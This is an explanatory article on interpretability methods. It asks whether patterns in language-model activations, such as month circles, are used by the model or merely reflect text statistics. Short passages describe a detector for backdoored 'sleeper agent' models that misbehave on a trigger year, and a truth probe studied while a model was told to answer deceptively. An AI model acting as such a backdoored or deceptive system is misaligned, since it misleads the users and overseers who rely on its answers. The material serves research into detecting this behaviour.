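# Activation structure that comes from the data and not from the model's computation

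## What separates a feature of the activations from a feature of the model?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. The network represents the text only as activations, which are long lists of numbers that each layer transforms and passes on. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that uses these numbers to try to work out what a model computes. Much of the work is finding patterns. For example, the activations for the names of the months might lie on a circle, or those for true and false statements might fall into two clusters.

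Such a pattern can be a variable in the model's computation that later layers use. It can also come from the text. Written language is full of regularities, and activations are functions of the input text, so the regularities reappear in the activations whether or not any layer uses them. Both can be true of the same pattern, and a plot of the activations looks the same in every case.

Researchers use the word "feature" for several different things. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four: a single neuron, a direction, an entry in a learned dictionary, and a node in a circuit (a group of components that together carry out one computation).

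### Residual stream, directions, and the tools for finding them

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector for each token position. This vector is the residual stream. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one position at a time. Both read the vector and add their output to it, so after two layers it is

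h₂ = h₀ + attention₁ + MLP₁ + attention₂ + MLP₂

where h₀ is the vector the model looks up for the token before any layer has run. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give this sum in general form, leaving out a rescaling step. One consequence matters for everything below. Whatever enters the sum stays there unless a later layer cancels it, so information can ride along to the last layer without any layer using it.

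A direction is a unit vector u in the space of activations, and the value of an activation h along it is the dot product u · h. The coordinate axes have no special role in the residual stream, so researchers look for directions at any angle.

To train a linear probe, researchers start with labeled examples, such as sentences marked true or false. They fit a vector w and a number b so that σ(w · h + b) predicts each sentence's label from its activation h, where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the probe also predicts the labels of new sentences accurately, the property is decodable.

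Principal component analysis (PCA) needs no labels. It subtracts the average activation, finds the direction u for which u · h varies most over the data, then finds the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to u, and so on. The first k of these directions reconstruct the centred activations with the least squared error of any k directions.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, …, usually several times more of them than the activation has dimensions, and rebuilds each activation from a handful:

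ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, trained to minimise ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The squared term penalises poor reconstruction, the other term penalises using many entries, and λ sets the balance between them. Each entry is called a latent. To name a latent, researchers (or another language model) read the texts on which its value is largest and look for what those texts have in common.

In their basic form, all of these methods take activations from one place in the network and don't account for what the later layers do with them.

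### The distinction and where it comes from

For some years, researchers hoped that activation data alone would be enough to identify a model's features. *Decomposing Activations into Features* (Hänni, Mendel and Kozaronek, 2023) described the goal as finding the "variables in terms of which a neural network thinks", and surveyed methods that search for them using only activations. The reasoning is roughly that the true variables would have some surprising property, such as allowing every activation to be rebuilt from a few directions at a time, so a set of directions with that property is probably the true one.

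Bilal Chughtai and Lucius Bushnaq of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, disputed that inference in January 2025. They argued that methods which decompose one layer's activations in isolation will probably find features of the activations, rather than the features of the model that people want. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) cites their argument.

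Features of the activations help describe the statistics of the activations. They could be defined as the features in whichever decomposition describes the activations in the fewest bits. Features of the model are the ones its computation uses. To define these, we could draw the whole model as a causal graph, with a node for each feature and an arrow wherever one feature is used to compute another. The features of the model would be those that make the graph simplest, with few arrows and clearly separate modules for separate jobs. Chughtai and Bushnaq offered both criteria as possible ways to define the distinction. The graph criterion leaves open how to measure simplicity in a network with millions of nodes. It also requires information about the rest of the network, while the bit count can be worked out from a table of activations.

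*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* considers a model that stores its variables linearly, so that a later layer can recover each variable's value as f · h for some vector f. Together, these variables need not add up to h, but an SAE looks for directions that do.

Some current definitions of "feature" use the stricter sense. Barez and colleagues call a structure in activation space a feature only if its activation both predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. By that standard, an SAE latent with a convincing label is only a candidate feature.

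### The curve example

In Chughtai and Bushnaq's simplest example, a model takes in two numbers, x and y, and computes a function f(x, y). Every data point lies on one complicated curve in the plane, so x and y are tightly related in the data. They assume that the trained model has not learned this relationship and treats x and y as independent inputs.

Suppose the function is x + 2y. The hidden layer stores h = xu + yv, where u and v are two directions at right angles, and the output layer computes u · h and v · h and combines them. If x and y could take any values, the activations would fill a plane, but over the actual data they trace out a copy of the curve. PCA would show the curve, a flexible enough probe could recover each point's position t along it, and an SAE with a large dictionary might give each short stretch its own latent.

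All of these findings would correctly describe the activations. Given the shape of the curve, the single number t is enough to specify the activations for each data point, whereas using x and y takes two numbers. But t is a poor choice for describing the model. The model's causal graph has a node for x and a node for y, each with an arrow to the output. Replacing them with t turns the simple sum x + 2y into a complicated function of t. The model also still returns x + 2y for points off the curve, where t is undefined.

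Moving an activation along the curve changes the output because it changes x and y, so an experimenter might wrongly conclude that the model uses t. A better test is to break the relation by changing x while holding y fixed, and see whether the model responds as it would if the curve did not exist. The output depends on both u and v, so every direction in this example is used, but the relation between them is not. Another of Chughtai and Bushnaq's examples, a layer that approximates x², does contain unused directions. Their remaining two concern dictionaries that divide a space differently from the way the model does.

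The assumption of blindness also matters. If each x occurs with only one y, a different model could ignore y and compute the answer from x alone, with the shape of the curve built into its later weights. The two models could have identical hidden activations and outputs on every data point.

Chughtai and Bushnaq argue that real models should resemble the blind one because their capacity is limited. Text carries traces of an enormous number of relationships in the world, but a finite model can learn to use only some of them, and the rest pass into the activations anyway. That seems right in general, but it doesn't help us decide whether a particular circle or cluster reflects a relationship the model uses.

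### Present, learned, used

Saying that a model "represents" a property may mean that the activations contain information about the property, that training put that information there, or that later computation uses it. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

A probe that works on new examples is enough to show that a feature is present in the activations. This is a weak claim, because anything a simple function can read off the text may well be readable from the activations too. *What do your logits know?* (2026) makes the usual point that probing measures whether information is available, not whether the model causally uses it. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) adds that a probe can score highly just by memorising which words go with which label.

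To show that training put the information there, a researcher has to compare the model with an untrained baseline, such as the same network with random weights. A probe accuracy of 95% is little evidence of this if a probe on the random network reaches 94%. In the curve example, the comparison would show little difference, because almost any random choice of u and v would preserve the curve just as well.

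Testing whether the model uses a feature requires an intervention. Researchers remove a direction from the activations (ablation) or replace part of the activations with values from another input (activation patching), then measure the change in the output. Barez and colleagues write the effect as M(normal run) − M(altered run), where M is a score such as how strongly the model favours the right answer over a wrong one.

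Showing that information is present in the activations does not show that the model uses it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) looks at trials on which a model gave a wrong answer. In one condition, a linear probe on the final layer could still pick out the correct answer 73.9% of the time, 37 times chance. The output did not reflect this information on those trials, but the model might well use the same information on trials it gets right.

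A weak probe result is also poor evidence that a position plays no part in the model's answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies image models that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the positions that cover the objects flipped the answer, even though probes could recover little about the count from them. In the last layer, probes recovered the count accurately from those positions, but patching them no longer affected the answer.

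A model can also use features that training did not create. In the curve example, the input already contains x and y, and training only determines how the output depends on them.

A model can also use a feature to a greater or lesser degree. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis et al., 2026) examined a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model was instructed to answer factual statements deceptively with "True" or "False". The paper ranked SAE latents by how closely each aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. The top 200 latents in each ranking had 22 in common. Removing 16 shared latents flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing equally large sets that ranked highly only for alignment with the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random sets flipped 1%.

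The probe-only latents thus fall somewhere between idle and important. When the researchers chose the latents on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the contrast shrank to 12.2% for the shared latents against 8.5% for the probe-only ones. Some advantage for the shared latents was expected, because they were chosen partly for how sensitive the answer was to them. Whether 6% or 8.5% counts as "used" depends on what it is compared with.

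Any measured effect also depends on the inputs, because it is an average over some set of texts. Bushnaq suggests that someone could destroy 95% of the circuits in GPT-4 without changing its output very much, because the remaining 5% might handle most of the common predictions. This is a conjecture, but if it is roughly right, a direction whose removal has no effect on ordinary text may still matter on rare text. Anyone who claims that a model does not use something should therefore report which inputs they tested.

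### Reading a direction labelled "deception" or "sadness"

Labels on directions usually come from the inputs, either the texts that activate a latent most or the categories in a probe's training data. For example, a latent might be labelled "sadness" because it is active on sad passages. It might only reflect which words tend to occur together. It might be a variable that the model uses to predict how a sad passage continues, or it might shape how the model itself behaves in conversation. The label fits all three possibilities equally well, but people tend to assume the third.

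The choice has practical consequences for "deception". Barez and colleagues describe a detector that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 for "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger, such as the year 2024, appears in the prompt. Its direction is the difference between average activations on contrasting prompts, such as one in which the assistant says yes when asked whether it is doing something dangerous and one in which it says no. The detector's AUROC was above 99%, which means it almost always ranked a triggered prompt above an untriggered one.

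MacDiarmid and colleagues thought that the two groups of activations lay so far apart that many directions would separate them. If so, the direction may be tracking the trigger or some other difference between the prompts, and its name only describes how it was built. Barez and colleagues argue that it can still work as an alarm, because a filter can use information in the activations without an account of the mechanism. But the alarm will catch future deception only if that deception leaves the same mark, and a result from models with a planted trigger is weak evidence that it will.

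Someone who wants to make a model honest by removing the direction also needs to show that the model uses it, because removal can't work otherwise. Even if the model does use it, removing it may not have the effect its label suggests. When Tiwari and colleagues removed 16 latents that their truth probe shared with the model, 86 of the model's answers on 800 statements changed from "True" to "False" and 4 changed the other way, but the answers became no more accurate.

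## How does structure in the data become a direction that nothing reads?

Suppose a layer computes y = Rh from an activation h, where R is a matrix of weights. Adding cu to h, where u is a direction and c is a number, changes y by cRu, so u has no effect on y exactly when Ru = 0. In a transformer, many layers read the same residual stream, so u is unused only if no layer's response to it affects the output.

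Activations can vary along a direction that nothing in the model reads. The variation may have been in the input text and passed through the model, or a computation may have produced it on the way to a result. A probe can also seem to detect a property that is absent from the activations, because it detects something correlated with that property.

### Correlations that pass through

The inputs to a layer have a covariance matrix Σ. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the inputs, and the other entries measure how far each pair rises and falls together. If the layer is linear, so that h = Wx, the activations have covariance

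Cov(h) = W Σ Wᵀ

where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged. W can rotate and stretch the pattern, but the activations come out uncorrelated only if W happens to undo the correlations in Σ, and most choices of W don't.

Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and give them a correlation of 0.9. The hidden layer carries both unchanged, and the output is x₁ − x₂. The variance along a direction u is uᵀΣu, which gives

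along (1, 1)/√2: (1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9)/2 = 1.9

along (1, −1)/√2: (1 + 1 − 2 × 0.9)/2 = 0.1

The total variance is 2, so (1, 1)/√2 accounts for 95% of it. Moving an activation along this direction changes x₁ and x₂ by the same amount, so their difference stays the same. The output depends only on the component along (1, −1)/√2, which accounts for the other 5% of the variance. PCA would list the unused direction first. A researcher who kept only that component would reconstruct 95% of the variance, but the output computed from the reconstruction would be zero for every input.

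If we change only the output, to x₁ + x₂, the activations stay the same, but the 95% direction now determines the output and the 5% direction has no effect on it.

Language models show a similar imbalance. A language model scores each candidate next token by taking the dot product of the final activation with a fixed vector for that token. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) found that, in 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, the vector for the top-ranked token was nearly perpendicular to the directions along which activations varied most across prompts.

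The parallel with the toy example is limited, though. When Guda disrupted the highest-variance directions left after setting aside the prediction direction, the generated text changed immediately. Disrupting the next group changed the text some tokens later, and the thousands of remaining low-variance dimensions were also necessary. So a direction can contribute almost nothing directly to the next token's score and still be used in computation that affects the generated text.

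### Random weights and exact copies

Clusters also pass through, even when nobody has trained W. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma concerns N points in a space of any dimension. It guarantees a linear map into k dimensions that keeps every squared distance between two points within a fraction ε of its original value, provided that

k ≥ 4 ln N / (ε²/2 − ε³/3)

For 10,000 points and a tolerance of 20%, the formula gives 4 × 9.21 / 0.0173, or about 2,130 dimensions. This result doesn't depend on how many dimensions the points started in.

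In the proof, the entries of W are independent draws from a normal distribution, scaled so that W preserves squared lengths on average. At this k, the chance that a given pair's squared distance is off by more than ε is at most 2/N². There are N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so the chance that at least one has an error that large is less than 1, and a suitable map must therefore exist. With about 3,190 dimensions, the same calculation gives a chance of any failure below 1 in 10,000. These sizes are realistic, since the residual streams of large models have thousands of dimensions.

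Suppose squared distances are at most 1 within each cluster and at least 4 between clusters. A map that meets the 20% tolerance keeps them at most 1.2 within clusters and at least 3.2 between clusters, so the clusters remain separate. *On the Stability of Deep Networks* (2014) proves a related result for deep networks with random weights, which preserve distances well enough that one can stably recover the original data from their activations.

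Multiplying by W preserves sparse structure in the same way. Let x = Dz + noise, where only a few entries of z are active at a time and the columns of D are their directions. Then Wx = (WD)z + W·noise, so the same few entries of z account for the new activations, now along the columns of WD. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) suggests this as one possible reason why sparse autoencoders find interpretable latents in randomly initialised transformers.

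The residual connection copies its input vector exactly, so no theorem is needed to show that it preserves the vector's structure. The residual stream starts as the embedding e(t), the vector the model looks up for token t, and the layers only add to it.

The current token's identity is clearly useful to early layers. It may no longer help the last layers, which have to predict the next token, but e(t) stays in the sum unless some layer cancels it by writing −e(t). Everything that follows from the token's identity stays too, such as the word's capitalisation, length and frequency in written English. A probe for any of these could succeed at the last layer even if the model stopped using them much earlier.

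### Proxies

Keep the same x₁ and x₂, but let the layer hold only x₁, so that h = x₁v for some direction v. The second variable never enters the network. A researcher who nevertheless trains a linear probe to predict x₂ from h will find that the best prediction is 0.9x₁. Its mean squared error is

1 − 2 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.9² = 0.19

Since x₂ has variance 1, the probe explains 81% of its variance (R² = 0.81). If the two variables are jointly normal, the probe predicts the sign of x₂ correctly about 86% of the time.

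The model may well use v, but it is a mistake to label v "x₂". If the researcher could change x₂ while holding x₁ fixed, neither the activation nor the probe's prediction would change. This is difficult to do with text, because x₁ might be the presence of certain angry words and x₂ the writer's anger. The researcher can instead test the probe on texts where one is present without the other, such as a calm article that quotes insults.

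Weak proxies also add up. Suppose the activations contain ten variables that each have a correlation of 0.5 with some property s and are otherwise independent of one another. Any one of them explains 25% of the variance of s. A linear probe that combines all ten reaches

R² = 1 − 1/(1 + 10 × 0.25/0.75) ≈ 0.77

The model might use each of the ten for a different purpose and never combine them. In that case, only the probe has a variable for s.

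One partial remedy is to reverse the regression and predict the activations from several properties at once. In the two-variable example, x₂ would add nothing once x₁ was in the regression. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) calls this an encoding probe and uses it to separate the contributions of syntax and vocabulary, which are correlated in ordinary text. The method controls only for the confounding properties that the researcher includes.

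### Leftovers from a computation

Chughtai and Bushnaq's x² example shows how a network can create unused directions through its own computation. Ten neurons each apply a simple function of the form ReLU(ax + b) to a number x, where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The next layer combines the ten results into an approximation of x². For x between 0 and 1, one set of weights that does this is

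aᵢ = ReLU(x − i/10), for i = 0, 1, …, 9

output = 0.1a₀ + 0.2(a₁ + a₂ + … + a₉)

This draws a straight line between each pair of neighbouring points 0, 0.1, 0.2, …, 1. The lines meet x² at those points and differ from it by at most 0.0025 in between.

The next layer reads one direction of the ten-dimensional activation space, (1, 2, 2, …, 2) scaled to length 1. The activations also vary along nine other directions at right angles to it. One of these is (2, −1, 0, …, 0)/√5. Moving along it doesn't change the output, because 0.1 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 0. The value along it, (2a₀ − a₁)/√5, rises steadily as x rises, so a sufficiently flexible probe could recover x exactly from this direction even though the next layer never reads it.

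Training would have shaped these leftover directions, since they consist of neurons needed for the computation, so a comparison with a random network might not expose them. The random network would have different leftover directions.

In this small network, you can find the useful direction by looking at the output weights. That is harder in Chughtai and Bushnaq's larger version, where they imagine an MLP layer whose 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 functions like this one, with only a few of the functions' inputs active at a time. The layer writes the results to a residual stream of 10,000 dimensions. Each function uses ten neurons, so each neuron serves 20 functions on average. Each function has its own ten-dimensional subspace in which perhaps one direction matters, and these subspaces have to overlap because the layer has only 40,000 dimensions.

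The output weights are less help here. They map 40,000 dimensions to 10,000, so at least 30,000 dimensions of the hidden layer can't affect the residual stream. But the 80,000 results share 10,000 dimensions, and no row of the weight matrix belongs to a single function. A direction left over from one function may also partly overlap with the direction that carries another function's result. Removing the leftover direction would then have no effect on some inputs and a small effect on others.

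An SAE trained on this layer would probably find several latents for each function. The latents for a given function would be active on roughly the same texts, because the function's neurons respond when its input is present. A person reading those texts could give each latent a plausible label. The latents would be a reasonable sign that the function is running, but a poor guide to what the layer passes on. The numbers in this example are illustrative, so we can't use them to estimate how much of a real model's activity consists of leftovers.

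### Why training leaves unused structure in place

Training does not clear all of this variation away, because gradient descent changes weights only where the change would affect the loss. With y = Rh, the gradient of the loss with respect to h is Rᵀg, where g is the gradient with respect to y. Its component along an unused direction u is u · Rᵀg = (Ru) · g = 0. While u stays unused, the weights that produce variation along u therefore get no gradient to increase or reduce it.

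The situation changes when a feature is not quite at right angles to everything downstream. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) analyses networks that learn one task and then another. An old feature that is never active during the new task receives no gradient, as above. If it is active and the new task has many readouts, it almost certainly overlaps with some of them, and the gradients compress it towards the directions that no readout responds to. Training can therefore create unused structure, since moving an interfering feature into those directions may be enough to stop the interference.

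Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, found something similar in a small autoencoder, a network that compresses its inputs and reconstructs them. Their training loss covered only the outputs for features other than the target. The target's contribution still weakened, because it interfered with the outputs being trained. The network could stop outputting the feature while more flexible predictors still detected information about it.

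In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) derived all the weights that give a two-layer linear network its lowest possible training error. They split the input space into directions that matter for the task, directions that vary in the data but are irrelevant to the task, and directions that never occur in the data. The hidden layer can carry the irrelevant directions in almost any arrangement, as long as the second layer can ignore them or cancel their effect. In one demonstration, they chose optimal weights that arranged the hidden representations of the training items in the shape of an elephant.

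Braun and colleagues then found that requiring robustness to noise in the weights removes this freedom. Requiring better performance on new data or robustness to noise in the inputs does not, because both depend only on the overall function from input to output. When noise is added to the weights that read the hidden layer, they pick up a little of every direction, including those irrelevant to the task, and the resulting error grows with the squared size of the hidden activations. The networks most robust to this noise carry no irrelevant input, and neither do networks with the smallest possible weights. For the task x₁ − x₂, such a network would store only the difference.

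Weight decay, a common addition to training that steadily shrinks weights, should therefore tend to remove unused structure. This argument is weaker for the residual stream. Braun's networks need weights to carry an irrelevant input forward, so dropping the input lets those weights shrink. A residual connection carries the embedding forward without weights, and a layer would need weights to cancel it.

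In experiments, training weakens features the task doesn't need but doesn't fully remove them. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained image classifiers on pictures in which they controlled shape, texture and colour independently. Linear probes could decode all three features above chance before any training. On a second set of images, where small letters formed the outline of a large one, probes on an untrained network's last convolutional layer identified either letter more than 60% of the time, against 4.3% by chance. Training made the feature the network was trained to classify easier to decode and the irrelevant features harder to decode, though they stayed above chance.

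Hermann and Lampinen also trained small networks on strings of 32 binary inputs, where half of the inputs encoded an easy feature and the other half encoded a hard one that required combining them nonlinearly. When a feature was useless for the task, a probe could still recover a single one of its inputs with about 80% accuracy. The probe could reliably decode the hard feature itself only when separate tests showed that the network relied on it. A network can pass on simple properties of its input by accident, but it is unlikely to do a complicated computation it has no use for. Decoding a property that is hard to compute from the input is therefore better evidence that the network uses it than decoding an easy one, as long as the probe is too simple to do the computation itself.

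More recent work finds the same kind of residue. *Beyond Decodability* examined speech models tuned for a single task. In the top layers of a model tuned to identify speakers, a probe could still decode phonetic information, although phonetic features contributed almost nothing to reconstructing the activations. Removing such residue seems to require an explicit penalty. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) studied image models that are supposed to pass only a set of named concepts to their final classifier. Most of the models also kept unrelated information. Adding a training penalty that restricts what the representation can hold removed most of it and largely preserved the concepts.

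Irrelevant information can also affect a network while it is still learning. *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (2025) trained networks continuously on a mixture of relevant and irrelevant inputs. The networks suppressed the irrelevant inputs at the output, but those inputs still added noise to the weight updates. The representations of the relevant inputs slowly drifted, while performance stayed the same. A direction that has no effect on the current output may therefore have influenced how the rest of the network developed.

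### Variance does not measure use

Small variance is not a reliable sign of unused structure, even though training suppresses irrelevant features. The x₁ − x₂ example shows this for correlated inputs. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, show that it is also true when the inputs are independent and the network uses every feature in question.

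Researchers trained a four-layer network to report two features of a string of binary inputs through separate outputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four others was odd. The network learned both perfectly and used each for one output. To measure how strongly the network represented a feature, the researchers predicted the activations from the feature's value and recorded the share of variance explained. A follow-up, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one about 5%. A plot of the first two principal components shows two distinct clusters for the easy feature and almost no trace of the hard one.

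Part of the gap in variance comes from the order of learning. The network learns the easy feature almost immediately, and the variance that feature explains keeps growing while the network learns the hard one. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap. The rest seems to arise because a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways, which spread its variance over more directions. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first and also counted every pattern of its four inputs, the gap disappeared. Transformers showed similar biases, with features that the model had to output earlier taking up more variance. These biases generally persisted under weight decay.

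If a researcher discarded everything below 10% of the variance in the two-feature network, they would lose the hard feature, and the network could no longer do half of its task.

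## Why do months form a circle, and does the model use it?

In several language models, the activations for the names of the months lie roughly on a circle, in calendar order. The circle stands out in a PCA plot, but high variance alone doesn't show that a model uses it. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) derived the circle from how often words appear near each other in text. They proved their results for static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector regardless of context, and then looked for the same shapes in language models.

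### From word counts to a circle

Take a large collection of text and count how often each pair of words appears within a few words of each other. Let Pᵢⱼ be the share of these nearby pairs that consist of words i and j, and let Pᵢ be how often word i turns up in any pair. If the two words had nothing to do with each other, Pᵢⱼ would equal PᵢPⱼ. Karkada and colleagues measure the departure from this as

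Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ))

Unrelated words score 0, and words that appear together twice as often as chance score 0.67.

Embedding algorithms such as word2vec fit word vectors w so that the dot product wᵢ · wⱼ approximates Mᵢⱼ. The vectors have far fewer dimensions than there are words, so they can't match the whole table. The closest match keeps only the eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a pattern φ that M only rescales by a factor λ, its eigenvalue (Mφ = λφ). Coordinate μ of word i is then φμ(i)√|λμ|, where φμ is the eigenvector with the μth-largest eigenvalue.

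Some words have a position on a scale, such as a month in the year or a city on a map. The main assumption in Karkada and colleagues' theory is that, after adjusting for how common each word is, the co-occurrence of two such words depends only on the distance between their positions. January and March should then be as strongly associated as June and August. The assumption describes both months and historical years well in English Wikipedia.

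For the months, every entry of the table is then C(a), where a is the gap in months. To find the eigenvectors, try a cosine, φ(j) = cos(θj), where j is the number of the month and θ = 2πn/12 for a whole number n, so that the pattern repeats after a year. Multiplying by the table gives

Σₐ C(a) cos(θ(j + a)) = cos(θj) Σₐ C(a) cos(θa) − sin(θj) Σₐ C(a) sin(θa)

The last sum is zero because C is the same for a months ahead and a months back. The result is the original cosine multiplied by λₙ = Σₐ C(a) cos(θa). A sine works equally well and has the same eigenvalue, so the components come in pairs with equal variance. Apart from an overall scale, month j has the coordinates

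√λ₁ cos(2πj/12), √λ₁ sin(2πj/12), √λ₂ cos(4πj/12), √λ₂ sin(4πj/12), …

The first pair goes around once a year, which makes a circle. The second pair goes around twice, so January and July land on the same point.

Whether a plot shows the circle depends on which pair has the most variance, and that depends on how C falls with distance. An exponential decay fits the Wikipedia counts well. Karkada and colleagues give the year a length of 2 and let the association shrink as exp(−distance/σ), adding up the contributions from the same month in earlier and later years. With many evenly spaced words, the variance of each component in pair n is proportional to

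2σ / (1 + π²n²σ²)

If σ = 1, the association falls by a factor of e, about 2.7, over six months. The formula gives 2/(1 + π²) ≈ 0.184 for the first pair and 2/(1 + 4π²) ≈ 0.049 for the second, so the first pair has about 3.7 times the variance of the second. For exactly twelve months, the ratio is about 3.5. A plot of the top two components, which hold about 61% of the variance among the months, therefore shows a circle. Adding a third component bends the circle into a saddle, a shape that earlier researchers had noticed in language models.

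With faster decay (σ = 0.1), the ratio would be only about 1.3, and a little noise could mix the two pairs.

### Why places and dates are easy to decode

Historical years don't wrap around, so their top two components form an open curve instead of a circle. For places, the components are waves across the map. In each case the largest components vary slowly from one word to its neighbours.

This explains why linear probes can read dates and coordinates from activations. A weighted sum of waves can approximate position itself, as in a Fourier series. Karkada and colleagues worked out the error for evenly spaced words on a loop, where position has to jump back to the start at some point. As the number of words grows, the share of the variance that a probe on the first R pairs leaves unexplained approaches

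1 − (6/π²)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/R²)

One pair leaves 39% unexplained, five pairs leave 11%, and ten pairs leave 6%. A probe can therefore recover a coordinate accurately even if the model has no separate variable for it. The same method works on static embeddings, which have no later layers that could use the coordinate.

Karkada and colleagues tested this on Wikipedia embeddings for the years 1900 to 2020, training each probe on 60 years and testing it on the others. As they added components, the error on the training years fell steadily. With about 60 components, the probe could fit those years almost perfectly, but its error on the other years rose sharply.

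### Deleting the months' own statistics

The embeddings came from 3.37 million Wikipedia articles and a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months formed the predicted circle, although Karkada and colleagues left "May" out when fitting the plot because it is also a common verb. They also found the circle in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, using prompts such as "The month of the year is January". When they gave Gemma only the month's name, "May" stayed out of place at every layer. With the longer prompt, it moved towards its place on the circle as the layers processed the context.

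The theory matches the shape but usually gets the absolute size of the components wrong. Gemma's activations also contain patterns from other sources. Gemma processes each year digit by digit, so years with the same last digits have similar activations. For US states, the largest component mostly separated two-token names from the rest, and the researchers dropped it before comparing the other components with a map.

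The circle does not depend on the months appearing near each other in text. Karkada and colleagues set every month–month entry of M to zero, as if the months co-occurred only by chance, and computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings from the altered table. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products between their embeddings closely matched the original entries.

The information came from other words. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. Suppose each seasonal word i has a peak time tᵢ, and its frequency at time t is P(i)(1 + g(t − tᵢ)), where g is a bump that averages to zero over the year. If the words are otherwise independent, averaging over the year gives

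Pᵢⱼ = PᵢPⱼ(1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ))

where K measures how much the two bumps overlap. Co-occurrence now depends only on the distance in time, so the theory's main assumption follows from the seasons. The largest eigenvalues grow with the number of seasonal words, while the deletion removes only 144 entries. With enough seasonal words, the deletion hardly changes the top eigenvectors.

Ten seasonal words were enough to put the months in order. As expected, the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not order them, because people use those words all year round.

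These results also show that the circle is learned. Month names reach a network as arbitrary token numbers, so in a fixed prompt, a network with random weights would put them in calendar order only by chance. Although the data determine the circle's shape, the circle differs from the clusters and correlations that pass unchanged through an untrained network.

### Calendar arithmetic

An obvious use for a circle of months would be to work out which month comes five months after November. Small networks trained only on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, use circles to do that arithmetic. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for similar circles in general language models.

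"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" grouped SAE latents that pointed in similar directions and reconstructed the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the reconstructed activations for days and months formed circles. The paper then tested models on prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is".

| Model | Days correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
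|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |

Guessing would get about 7 of the day problems and 12 of the month problems right. GPT-2 therefore can't do the arithmetic even though it has the circles, so finding a circle in a model is no evidence that the model calculates with it.

In the two larger models, Engels and colleagues edited the activation at the day or month named in the prompt. They moved it to the position of a different day or month on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. In Mistral, they also tried points inside and outside the circle, and found that the answer depended mainly on the angle.

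This is good evidence that the models read the day or month from that plane, but it doesn't show that they calculate by moving around the circle. Each day is also a distinct point, so a later layer could turn each point into a number without using the fact that Sunday is next to Monday. The intervention would have the same effect either way.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B uses ordinary addition to calculate months. For "six months after August", the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and later converts 14 to February.

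The month and the number of months both reach the last token of the prompt by layer 18. To find them, the researchers trained a method that searches for a small subspace in which patching has a predicted effect. For example, patching the month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer to December. Just before the layer's MLP, patching the month worked in 93% of tests and patching the number of months in 98%. After the MLP, patching the month worked about 80 percentage points less often, and the researchers could patch the answer instead, so this MLP is where the model combines the month and the number.

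At this point, the researchers found no reliable circle for the answer, although one appeared in layers 22 to 25. They searched only the five directions with the most variance, so they could have missed a smaller one. Patching between tasks gives stronger evidence. When they patched the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they patched from a question about months into an addition problem, the model gave the ordinary sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time. Questions whose sums were 3 and 15 produced different numbers, even though the answer to both is March.

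The model represents the sum n as several waves, each with components cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T) for some period T. The wave with T = 2 shows whether the sum is odd or even, and the wave with T = 10 gives its last digit. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on plain addition and recovered waves with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Changing these waves also changed the model's answers to calendar questions. Those answers relied mostly on the shorter periods, mainly 2, 5 and 10 for days of the week. The computation did not rely on a period of 12 for months or 7 for days.

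To change the answers this way, the researchers had to make the waves ten times their natural size, which weakens that evidence somewhat. But they also found 28 neurons in layer 18 that write these waves for all the tasks. Setting these neurons to zero cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other MLP neurons in the layer to zero cut it only to 86%.

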